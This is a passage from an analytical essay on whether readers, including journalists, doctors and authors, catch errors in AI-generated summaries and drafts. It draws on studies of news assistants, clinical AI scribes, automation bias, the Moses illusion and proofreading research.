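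In all four cases, the assistant replaced what the source reported with something an informed reader would readily believe. General knowledge does little to help readers catch such errors and may even make the errors more convincing. Journalists at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle similarly found the answers as a whole convincing on a first reading, and noticed factual errors and missing nuance only when they examined them more closely.

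Having the sources wasn't always enough to check an answer, either. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, its reviewer saw that many figures in the answer were in neither of the two cited sources. The reviewer found it nearly impossible to establish whether those figures were true.

Georgia's public broadcaster, GPB, asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it in GPB's reporting and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not. This kind of error is particularly relevant to personal notes, because they are full of gaps. The beekeeper's notes, for example, don't record a mite treatment for hive 2. Software could tell her that, according to her notes, she never treated it, although she may just not have written it down.

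### Errors the journalists may have missed

A team at each broadcaster reviewed every significant issue the journalists had flagged, to make sure it had clear evidence and was in the right category. The team also checked that the journalists had recorded sourcing issues correctly, and the central organisers then rechecked the data. This procedure could remove false alarms, but it wasn't designed to find issues the journalists had missed. If a journalist overlooked an altered quotation and rated the answer as free of issues, nobody had to check that answer again.

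The true share of answers with significant inaccuracies may therefore be higher than 20%. Suppose the review removed every false alarm and the journalists caught 72% of these answers, the same detection rate as the researchers in *STORYSUMM*. The true share would then be 20 ÷ 0.72, or about 28%. With a detection rate of 90%, it would be about 22%. The actual detection rates of the journalists and the fiction writers are unknown.

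Some false alarms could also have survived, because the people reviewing the flags worked for the same broadcasters as the journalists who had raised them and may have shared their idea of what counted as significant. The share of answers with a significant issue varied widely between broadcasters, from 26% to 67% across the 23 sets. Each set contained about 118 answers, so if the true rate had been 45% everywhere, chance alone would typically have produced a range of about 36% to 54%. For accuracy, the observed range was 8% to 40%.

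Assistants may well be worse in some languages, or with some broadcasters' websites. The EBU acknowledges that some journalists may also have been stricter than others, despite written guidance, videos and examples meant to prevent this. Each broadcaster rated only the answers to its own prompts, so the data can't show whether low ratings came from strict reviewers or bad answers.

The study had no lay comparison group, so it can't show whether the journalists' knowledge helped them catch more errors. A careful lay reader with the BBC article open could have seen that Perplexity had changed Graham's words. The journalists also had no human-written answers to rate for comparison, and they knew that every answer came from AI. Hiding the assistants' names made it harder to favour one company over another, though a journalist might have recognised Perplexity by its long lists of links.

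The journalists' employers had a stake in the result. According to DW, Deutsche Welle's news site, the EBU's members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. The EBU had also joined "Facts In: Facts Out", a campaign for AI companies to take more responsibility for how their products handle news. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part in the study, is one of several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. These interests could have influenced close decisions, though they don't make the findings wrong.

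They would probably matter most for criteria that depended on taste. NOS objected to ChatGPT's phrase "positive steps in the fight against climate change" because some people might consider the measures inadequate or harmful. Many readers would see nothing wrong with it. Checking a quotation against its source leaves much less room for opinion, although a journalist still has to decide whether a difference is significant. The examples of altered quotations are therefore stronger evidence than the figures for added opinion.

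The wording of the prompts may also have caused some errors. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources, typically by crediting the broadcaster without linking to anything it had published. The prompts asked for the broadcaster's sources, and the organisers suspect that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without using its work. People who ask an ordinary question about the news might see fewer such claims. The beekeeper makes a similar request whenever she asks what her notes say, so she should check that a sentence beginning "according to your notes" leads to a note.

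### The fall from 51% to 37%

The BBC's share of the data from the 22 broadcasters can be compared with its first study, though the full results can't. The share of BBC answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this fall would be about 6 to 22 percentage points, so the fall was probably not due to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily have been due to chance. The share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%.

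Some of the improvement may have come from changes to the test. The organisers of the second round had to settle the questions further in advance, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. But the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which would tend to make the second round look worse. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, and its accuracy did not improve.

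A lower rate can also mean that reviewers missed more errors. If the assistants' errors had become harder to catch, as newer models' errors were in *STORYSUMM*, the journalists would have recorded fewer even if the true number had stayed the same. Nothing suggests that this explains the whole fall, but it remains possible because the study counted only flagged errors.

### How far the public trusts AI summaries

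In an Ipsos survey that the BBC published with the second study, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, as did almost half of those under 35. In the same survey, 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors, so SVT's reviewer seems to have been right to worry about Gemini's false description of the broadcaster.

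People who trust AI summaries might still notice errors in them, such as one about their own town, but the survey didn't test this. People also aren't always confident about what they read. The EBU cites research in which only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true.

But people who trust an answer have little reason to open its sources, and the errors in the Bardella and Sullivan answers were hard to find any other way. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The journalists reported that checking a single answer thoroughly could take several hours, which is more time than most people would spend. The fiction writers needed only five to ten minutes to review the summaries of a story they had written, but the two tasks are very different,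 and a news answer may cite a dozen pages that the reviewer has never seen.

### Tests of newer assistants

The broadcasters' percentages are for free assistants from mid-2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models have since replaced both. The BBC and the EBU do not seem to have repeated the study. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures, and it put the share of people using chatbots for news at 10%.

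Researchers outside the BBC have used its journalism to test newer models. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 factual questions to six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, over two weeks in February 2026. They based the questions on reports that six of the BBC's regional services had published the same day. This is a better test of how well chatbots keep up with events than the broadcasters' second study, whose questions had to be settled early. It doesn't show whether journalists would notice a changed word in a longer answer.

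For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a team at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored repeated answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive questions. But some models presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. BBC journalists had found both kinds of error, including the claim about energy prices in Northern Ireland. Full Fact's staff are trained checkers and were not defending a broadcaster's archive, so the BBC's reviewers are unlikely to have reported such errors only because of their employer's interests.

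## Doctors check AI drafts about their own patients

The journalists could spend hours on one answer because checking was the purpose of the exercise, but doctors check AI text during a working day, with software that is supposed to save them time. Their medical expertise makes them a good test of whether expertise is enough to catch errors when time is short.

Doctors use two main kinds of tool. An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and has a language model write the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. The doctor took part in the conversation, which is close to having written the source. When a patient sends a question through the hospital's website, a message-drafting tool uses the patient's medical record to draft a reply for the doctor to edit and send. For these replies the doctor is mainly a domain expert, who may not have seen the patient for months and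 may not remember the record.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty replies

Biro and colleagues reported the most direct test of message drafts in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary care doctors around Baltimore and Washington and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

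- One misspelled the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors.

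Some doctors edited a faulty draft and still left the error in. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error but no more than nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four must have changed something else. A hospital that used edits to measure checking would have counted those doctors as careful.

In a survey after the task, 95% of the doctors found the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them, 75% thought they were safe to use and 70% called them accurate.

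The patients were fictitious, so the doctors had no history with them and could rely only on their general medical knowledge. That should have been enough to catch the omission in the case of the child with ketoacidosis, but only five of the 20 doctors flagged it. However, the study had no comparison group of doctors who wrote replies without AI, and some of the 20 might have given outdated vaccine advice on their own. The average also depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose, because there were only four.

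Doctors in real clinics seem less willing to send a draft unedited. In a 16-week Dutch trial, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages and started from the draft in 58% of them. Only 227 messages, about a quarter, kept more than a tenth of the suggested text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that few clinicians used the drafts in live trials, and those who did nearly always had to edit them. Deleting a draft removes the risk of missing an error in it, but saves the doctor little time.

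### Errors in drafts of consultation notes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of scribe errors. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings of real doctors with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. One AI model searched the notes for errors. Two models then tried to refute each important error, with a third to break ties. By this standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error.

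Of the 618 errors that remained, 34% were wrong statements, 29% were additions and 23% were omissions. Some errors were counted more than once, and the researchers estimate that about 265 were distinct. The table gives six examples, with a guess at how the doctor who held the consultation might detect each one.

| What happened | What the scribe wrote | How the doctor might notice |
|---|---|---|
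| The consultation was by telephone | Findings from a physical examination | By remembering that there was no examination |
| The patient's name was inaudible | "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand, as the name | By reading the name |
| The doctor advised up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day | By checking the dose |
| A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies | An aspirin allergy | By remembering the answer, or asking again |
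| The doctor proposed a thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead | The thumb splint, as treatment given | By remembering the change of mind |
| The doctor told the patient it was probably gastroenteritis | The advice, but no diagnosis | By asking what is missing |

A colleague who read the note about the thumb splint would have no reason to doubt it. The doctor who saw the patient is more likely to spot the error, provided they read that line before they forget the consultation. The halved dose is harder to spot, because 500 mg is an ordinary dose of paracetamol.

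The scribes had no access to patient records, which in a real clinic might have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of faulty notes to 24.8%. The standard of review affects the results much more. When the researchers replaced their strict instruction to the reviewing model with a lenient one, the share of suspected errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the notes in their sample contained an error, depending on the standard.

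Two clinicians, one of whom had no part in the study, checked samples of the results. They upheld 32 of the 33 errors they saw, but they also upheld all 13 suspected errors that the models had rejected. The researchers had mixed these in without labels. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the flagged errors may be real, or that clinicians may tend to accept whatever someone asks them to check.

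*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe with real patients for two months in 2024. The doctors rated 356 drafts of notes on their own consultations, typically about four hours after the visit. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and real information from the visit that was misattributed or didn't belong in the note in 9.3%. They judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. In one case, the scribe added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

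The questionnaire defined an omission as something the doctor would have included if they had written the note. Only the doctor can apply that definition with confidence, and it covers differences in taste as well as dangerous omissions. Even so, the 18% figure is close to the 15.4% of notes in which Fox and colleagues found an omission. Neither figure includes errors that the reviewers overlooked, and the doctors at Davis had volunteered to try the software early.

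### What doctors change before they sign

In the scribe maker's editing figures for 960 notes at Davis, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. These figures are weak evidence of how carefully the doctors checked, since they had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. One doctor changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%, so some were probably rewriting for style.

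Doctors do correct the substance of AI drafts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 713 edits to 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine. Forty per cent of the edits concerned tests, procedures and other orders, and 27% concerned medication. Only 7% swapped everyday words for medical ones or the reverse. One clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. Many of the edits added detail to a draft that wasn't wrong, so those additions can't be counted as caught errors.

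In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described some edits they could make only because they had been in the room. In one case, the AI scribe recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. In another, a nurse came in to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy order, and the scribe included the discussion in the note. Both errors would have looked like ordinary medical history to anyone who wasn't there.

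Doctors also add the kind of qualification that the beekeeper lost when "maybe the syrup" became "the syrup". Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of AI drafts with the final versions. Where clinicians reworded a passage, they added 10,381 expressions such as "likely" or "may" and removed 6,990. The most common substitution was "possibly" for "likely". Doctors who reworded a draft evidently paid attention to how certain it sounded, but an added "possibly" doesn't prove that the scribe had dropped one, because the doctor may have grown less sure after the visit or wanted protection against a lawsuit.

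None of these studies counted the errors left in the notes that doctors signed, and it seems nobody else has either. Sorin and Klang called for such research in *AI Scribe Safety* (August 2026), noting that later notes, referrals and other AI tools may copy an error from a signed note.

By a rough calculation, if doctors corrected only a third of the faulty notes, as they did with the faulty messages in the study by Biro and colleagues, about 21% of signed notes would still contain an error by the strict standard of Fox and colleagues. If they corrected 80%, about 6% would. Doctors checking a note of a consultation they held that morning should do better than those checking replies to fictitious patients, but no study has established how much better.

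### Notes that doctors write themselves

Doctors made mistakes in their notes long before AI. *MEDEC* (2024) cites a US survey in which one in five patients who had read a clinical note reported finding a mistake, and 40% of those patients thought it was serious. Patients took part in the consultation and know their own history, so they have much the same advantage over outsiders in spotting mistakes as the doctor does.

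A fair comparison needs AI and human notes of the same consultations. Fox and colleagues describe one such study, by Palm and colleagues (2025), which found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes. A company that makes an AI scribe ran the study, and the reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about each note. The 20% may also be too high, because a doctor can properly record something that nobody said aloud, such as how the patient walked, and a reviewer who has only the conversation might count it as invented.

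Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard cases. Thirty raters, who didn't know which notes came from AI, scored the human notes higher on every measure of quality. The gap is smaller when the source is a written record. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, the AI summary got the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases. Raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries. One summary attributed an increase in a diabetes drug to "worsening control", but the rater opened the full record and found that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated it.

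On this evidence, a scribe's draft has more errors than a doctor's own note, though not overwhelmingly more. These comparisons used uncorrected drafts, so they don't show whether a draft that a doctor has corrected is better or worse than a note the same doctor would have written alone, which is what matters for patients.

### Why doctors miss errors

Biro and colleagues suggest automation bias, or checking a machine's output too little, as one reason the doctors missed so many errors. A missed error doesn't prove automation bias, because the doctor might have made the same mistake alone. So researchers look for cases where someone gives the right answer unaided, then changes it after seeing wrong advice.

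In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task at least two weeks later with an AI program's estimates beside the images. In 38 of 560 cases (about 7%), an expert abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one. The AI still made the experts more accurate on average, and those with more professional experience relied on it less.

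Experience also helped, but only partly, in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

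AI training does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial in which 44 doctors, each with 20 hours of such training, worked through six invented cases and were free to consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice was sound.

Time pressure could be one cause of automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues imposed a time limit on half the images. The experts did not abandon correct estimates more often under the limit, but their errors were larger when they did. Their final answers in those cases were off by about 28 percentage points on average, compared with 19 without the limit, according to *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier report of the experiment.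 Time pressure therefore seems to worsen automation bias without being necessary for it. The experiment used images, though, and a hurried reader of a long note can also skip whole paragraphs.

In the clinic, the software may save less time than a proper check takes. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds per message. A doctor could easily spend that long opening the patient's record to confirm one dose. TechTarget reports a similar worry about scribes, that employers who expect doctors to work faster will leave them less protected time to review the notes.

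Fluent text is another possible cause, since a confident, well-written paragraph may seem more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly. The pathologists saw only a number and the radiologists only a category, yet both still showed automation bias, so the bias doesn't require fluent prose. Testing whether fluent prose makes it stronger would require giving doctors the same wrong advice in polished and clumsy versions.

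Biro and colleagues also suspect that the doctors relaxed because most of the drafts were fine, which "may have resulted in vigilance decrement", a decline in attention during long monitoring. Four of the study's 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, whereas doctors at Davis found a potentially serious error in only about one in 19 notes (5%). If rarer errors make doctors less watchful, they may miss a larger share of errors in practice than they did in the study. Laboratory researchers have deliberately varied the error rate, but no study of doctors checking AI drafts seems to have done so.

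Time pressure and rare errors matter more as AI scribes improve, because doctors have less reason to read better drafts closely and their employers have a stronger case for cutting the time allowed for reading.

### Warnings beside the advice

Warnings about the AI's accuracy helped doctors in a randomised trial, although the task was diagnosis rather than checking drafts. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each piece of advice. The ratings were averaged from three other language models. This group scored significantly higher on diagnostic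 reasoning, but because it received both kinds of warning together, the trial can't show which one helped.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* finds that AI explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, which is a reason to show the relevant lines of the patient's record next to a drafted reply.

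A traffic light for clinical notes would probably catch false statements better than omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the census by Fox and colleagues, tested language models as checkers. On texts from *MEDEC* that doctors had labelled, the best model caught 51.3% of the wrong statements, with a false alarm rate of 10%. The same design caught 8.3% of notes with something missing, with a false alarm rate of 6.5%, which is hardly better than flagging notes at random. Telling the model to check for completeness as well made it flag more of both the correct and the faulty *MEDEC* texts, but it got no better at telling them apart. A green light beside a note that leaves out a patient's allergy could therefore make the doctor less likely to notice the omission.

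## Experiments on why knowledgeable people miss errors

Many of the doctors who sent faulty drafts must have known the facts that contradicted them. Automation bias may explain some of those misses, but psychologists have found that people miss errors in much the same way when no machine is involved. Their experiments help explain when knowledge helps readers catch errors. One of them also seems to put authors at a disadvantage, because its participants were worse at proofreading their own writing than someone else's.

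### The Moses illusion

If someone asks how many of each animal Moses brought aboard the Ark, the usual answer is two, even from people who know that the Bible story is about Noah. Psychologists call this lapse the Moses illusion.

*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) traces the research back to 1981, when Erickson and Mattson asked people several such questions after warning them that some might be faulty. Even on facts they knew, participants answered 52.3% of the faulty questions as though nothing were wrong. The figure fell to 26.5% when the researchers turned each question into a statement that began with the wrong name and asked whether it was true. The illusion disappeared when the wrong name was wholly unrelated, such as Nixon.

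A common explanation is partial matching, in which people accept a sentence if enough of it fits what they know, without comparing every word. In the Moses question, an ark, pairs of animals and an Old Testament figure fit well. The illusion is stronger when the wrong name is close to the right one in meaning or sound. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* gives the example of a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accept the question even though they know Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) also attributes the effect to closeness in meaning, and proposes that a reader has both a correct and an incorrect intuition about such a sentence.

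Distortions in grounded answers often have the same structure. When the answer attributed hive 3's fondant to hive 2, the fondant, the month and the beekeeper were all correct, and only the hive number was wrong. A claim that she had moved her bees to Portugal would be more like the question about Nixon. Partial matching would help explain why readers who check from memory catch crude fabrications more easily than small distortions.

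Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people fall for the illusion out of politeness or because they aren't trying. They gave each participant 40 trivia questions, 20 of them faulty, and always included an option to say that the question was unanswerable. In one experiment, some students gained 15 or 30 cents for every correct answer and lost the same amount for every wrong one. In the table, every answer of "unanswerable" is counted as a flag.

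| Participants | Faulty questions answered as if sound | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 students, rewarded with chocolate | 49% | 39% | 11% |
| 200 online workers | 53% | 32% | 2% |
| Students, fixed payment only | 48% | 40% | 11% |
| Students, 15 cents per answer | 45% | 43% | 11% |
| Students, 30 cents per answer | 40% | 45% | 11% |

The best-paid students could earn up to €12 on top of their €4 fee, but they accepted 40% of the faulty questions. The extra money reduced that share by about a sixth and did not significantly increase the number of correct answers overall. Not knowing the facts also explains little of the effect. After the main task, the online workers answered direct questions about the same facts. When Speckmann and Unkelbach counted only the facts each worker had got right, the share of faulty questions accepted fell only from 54% to 52%.

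On this evidence, an author's wish not to be misrepresented may not help much if the author already reads attentively. It would help a careless author more, and carelessness probably explains some of the missed errors in *STORYSUMM*.

How people check may matter more than how motivated they are. Erickson and Mattson roughly halved the illusion by moving the doubtful name to the front of the sentence and asking people to judge it. The beekeeper could do something similar by asking "Was it hive 2 that got the fondant?" instead of reading the whole sentence and waiting for something to seem wrong. The form of the check may also explain why the fiction writers marked errors in summaries they had already rated as faithful.

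### Experts inside and outside their own field

People may have met the facts in trivia questions only a few times. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) tested whether the illusion disappears when people know the subject very well. Graduate students in biology and history answered questions from both fields while watching for errors. One question replaced gold with oil: "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" The psychologist Lisa Fazio, writing in The Conversation, gives an example from biology: "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?"

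The biologists and the historians each fell for faulty questions in their own field less often than the other group did. If one group had simply read more carefully, it would have done better in both fields, so the experiment is good evidence that knowing a subject helps people catch errors in it. It also includes a comparison with outsiders, which Huang and colleagues' study lacked.

But expertise did not eliminate the illusion. Experts still missed errors in their own field when the wrong words were bold and underlined, so they probably didn't skip over those words. Cantor and Marsh suggest that even experts sometimes judge a statement using a shortcut that usually works, without retrieving what they know. If so, the beekeeper might look at a doubtful claim that software had highlighted without comparing it with her memory.

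The experts in this experiment also had an advantage that authors may lack. A historian has probably come across the gold rush many times, whereas the beekeeper gave hive 3 its fondant once, in February. Her knowledge of bees should help her as the historians' knowledge helped them, but she may remember a single note much less well than they remember the gold rush.

Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, varied the share of faulty questions and found that participants were better at catching errors when errors were more common. If people who check AI answers behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of the errors as models improve. They would probably still be better off. If a model's error rate fell from 10% to 2% and a reader's detection rate fell from 60% to 40%, the reader would miss 1.2 errors per 100 claims instead of 4. But the reader would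 then miss most of the errors, and might conclude from finding so few that hardly any remain.

### False statements that come to seem true

A reader who misses an error once may find it harder to catch the next time. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people mistake this ease, or fluency, for a sign of truth.

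In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio and her colleagues found that repeating false statements, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", made them seem truer even to people who knew the right answer. Psychologists had generally assumed that repetition has this effect only when people don't know the answer. A statement can seem truer than before and still seem false, so the result doesn't mean that people came to believe the Atlantic is the largest ocean.

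The researchers also compared two mathematical models of how people reach a verdict. Let k be the probability that a reader retrieves the relevant knowledge, f the probability that the reader relies on fluency, and g the probability that a reader with neither to go on guesses "true". If people consult their knowledge first and use fluency only when they find nothing, then

chance of accepting a repeated false statement = (1 − k) × [f + (1 − f)g]

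If fluency comes first, and people search their memory only when they don't rely on it, then

chance of accepting a repeated false statement = f + (1 − f)(1 − k)g

If k = 0.8, f = 0.2 and g = 0.5, the chance of accepting the statement is 12% when knowledge comes first and 28% when fluency does. The difference is largest for a reader who could always retrieve the right answer (k = 1). That reader never accepts the statement under the first formula but accepts it 20% of the time under the second. Fazio and her colleagues favoured the model in which fluency comes first, but the question is still open. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) has since re-examined their model.

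People can also repeat errors they have read when they are later asked what they know. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions, then two weeks later had them read stories containing errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb". On a later test, participants repeated some of the errors. According to Fazio's article in The Conversation, they were equally likely to repeat an error whether or not it contradicted something they had known two weeks before. Bottoms and colleagues also found that people who missed an error in a question were more likely to give it as an answer afterwards.

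That last result also suggests that the Moses illusion may be stronger than some experiments indicate. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested their online workers' knowledge after asking the faulty questions. Someone who had just read about Moses and the Ark might have answered "Moses" on that test, and the researchers would then have counted a person who fell for the illusion as someone who didn't know the story.

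Software that answers from notes may well repeat its errors, because similar questions retrieve the same passages for the same model to read. If the beekeeper reads three times that felt saved hive 1, the claim will probably seem more familiar each time, and she may eventually remember it as her own conclusion. No experiment cited here tested this with personal notes, but her memory of a mild winter is presumably less secure than most people's knowledge of who invented the light bulb.

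### Proofreading one's own writing

Most writers have missed a mistake in their own text despite rereading it many times. The evidence that authors are worse than other people at finding such mistakes is mixed.

Knowing a text can help a proofreader. *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise* (Burgoyne, 2019) describes experiments from the 1980s in which Levy and colleagues had some participants read a clean version of a passage several times before looking for errors in a faulty version. These participants worked faster and found about 10% more misspellings than people who saw only the faulty version. They were also better at finding wrong words that were spelled correctly, such as "major" for "mayor", possibly because they could compare the text with the meaning they already knew.

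Daneman and Stainton tested authors in 1993. Participants spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life, and the researchers then added errors, such as "student like" for "student life". After a 20-minute break, each participant proofread one of the following:

- the essay they had just written
- someone else's essay, after reading a clean version three times
- someone else's essay that they had never seen

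Everyone knew that the essays contained added errors. People who proofread their own essay found 20% fewer errors than people who proofread a familiar essay by someone else, and that second group found 7% more than people who proofread an unfamiliar essay. If both figures are relative differences, people who proofread their own essay found about 14% fewer errors than those with an unfamiliar one (1.07 × 0.8 ≈ 0.86).

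In a second experiment, the participants waited two weeks before proofreading and were then as accurate on their own essays as on a familiar essay by someone else. Daneman and Stainton concluded that the handicap came from extreme familiarity with a fresh text, not from having written it. An author who has just finished an essay may read only an occasional word and fill in the rest from memory.

Later experiments cast doubt on even that handicap. *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading* reports two experiments that tracked participants' eye movements. In one, authors were no worse at proofreading their own essays than other people's. In the other, authors first studied their own essays to become overfamiliar with them, and the resulting handicap was weak and not statistically significant. The popular belief that people can't proofread their own work therefore has less support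 than one might expect.

All readers in these later experiments missed more errors in grammatical words, such as articles and pronouns, than in words with more content. Burgoyne cites an earlier study in which readers' eyes paused on 83% of content words but only 38% of grammatical ones. Some of the words that matter most in notes are just as short and easy to skip. The beekeeper might open her note to check the claim about felt and still miss the "could" in "Could be the felt".

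### Why a poor proofreader can be a good checker

Even if authors are poor proofreaders of work they have just written, they could still be good at checking AI answers, because memory plays a different role in the two tasks. A proofreader compares the words on the page with the words that should be there. When authors remember the intended words well and the page is almost identical, they can see what they meant to write without reading the actual text.

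The beekeeper has never seen the sentences in an AI answer, so she has to read them and can't fill them in from memory. She can then compare the answer with what she remembers about her notes and her hives. She is also looking for a different kind of mistake, since current models rarely misspell words but do get claims wrong.

Experiments support only parts of this argument. Levy and colleagues showed that familiarity with a text can help people find errors in it, and Daneman and Stainton found no handicap for authors after two weeks. Cantor and Marsh showed that people catch more false claims in a field they know. Nobody in these experiments checked an answer based on their own notes, so the claim that an author with an AI answer resembles an expert with a faulty question is an inference. The claim that new wording protects authors from reading what they expect is also an inference. Researchers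 could test the second inference by giving authors the same false claim twice, once in the authors' own phrasing and once in a paraphrase.

If the inference is right, the proofreading problem should return when an answer copies the author's phrasing. One of the beekeeper's notes begins "Syrup for hives 1 to 3". If an answer began "Syrup for hives 1 to 4", it would look like the sentence she remembered, and she might miss the changed number even though she hadn't fed hive 4 that autumn. The risk should be greatest soon after she wrote the note. It may also grow if she works an AI answer into her own draft and rereads it many times, because the answer becomes familiar too.

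Waiting before checking would reduce that risk, but it would also give her time to forget. Waiting two weeks is fine if an author plans to compare the answer with the notes, but probably not if she relies on memory.

### Misremembering who wrote a text

To check from memory, authors must also be able to tell their own ideas and sentences from other people's. *The AI Memory Gap* describes an earlier experiment in which participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying sentences from an experimenter. They later credited much of the material to the wrong person. People also unknowingly claim one another's ideas after brainstorming together, and programmers often believe they wrote code they copied.

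The paper, published in 2025 and included in a computing conference in April 2026, tested whether people make the same mistake with AI. 184 adults in Britain and the United States suggested five solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each solution. A chatbot supplied half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in every combination. About a week later, participants saw the sentences again and said where the idea and the wording had come from. The table gives the paper's estimates of how often they correctly identified the source of the idea.

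| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% |

When participants had put an AI idea into their own words and had to say whether the idea was theirs or the AI's, they wrongly said it was theirs more than half the time. They also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

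Another test in the experiment is closer to what the beekeeper has to do with an invented quotation. Each participant saw 60 sentences in the second session, 20 of which were new. Participants wrongly remembered working on 27% of the new sentences, and on 39% of those about a problem they had dealt with the week before. The new sentences about familiar problems were meant to be easy to reject, since each contained a distinctive name, such as a brand of genetically modified kelp for cleaning the ocean. Plainer sentences might have fooled more people.

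Participants rarely failed to recognise a sentence that was entirely their own. The researchers estimate that they remembered 97.6% of those, so they forgot about 2.4%. The strength of each kind of evidence follows from the ratio of the two groups' rates:

- Not remembering a sentence: 61% ÷ 2.4% ≈ 25
- Remembering a sentence: 97.6% ÷ 39% ≈ 2.5

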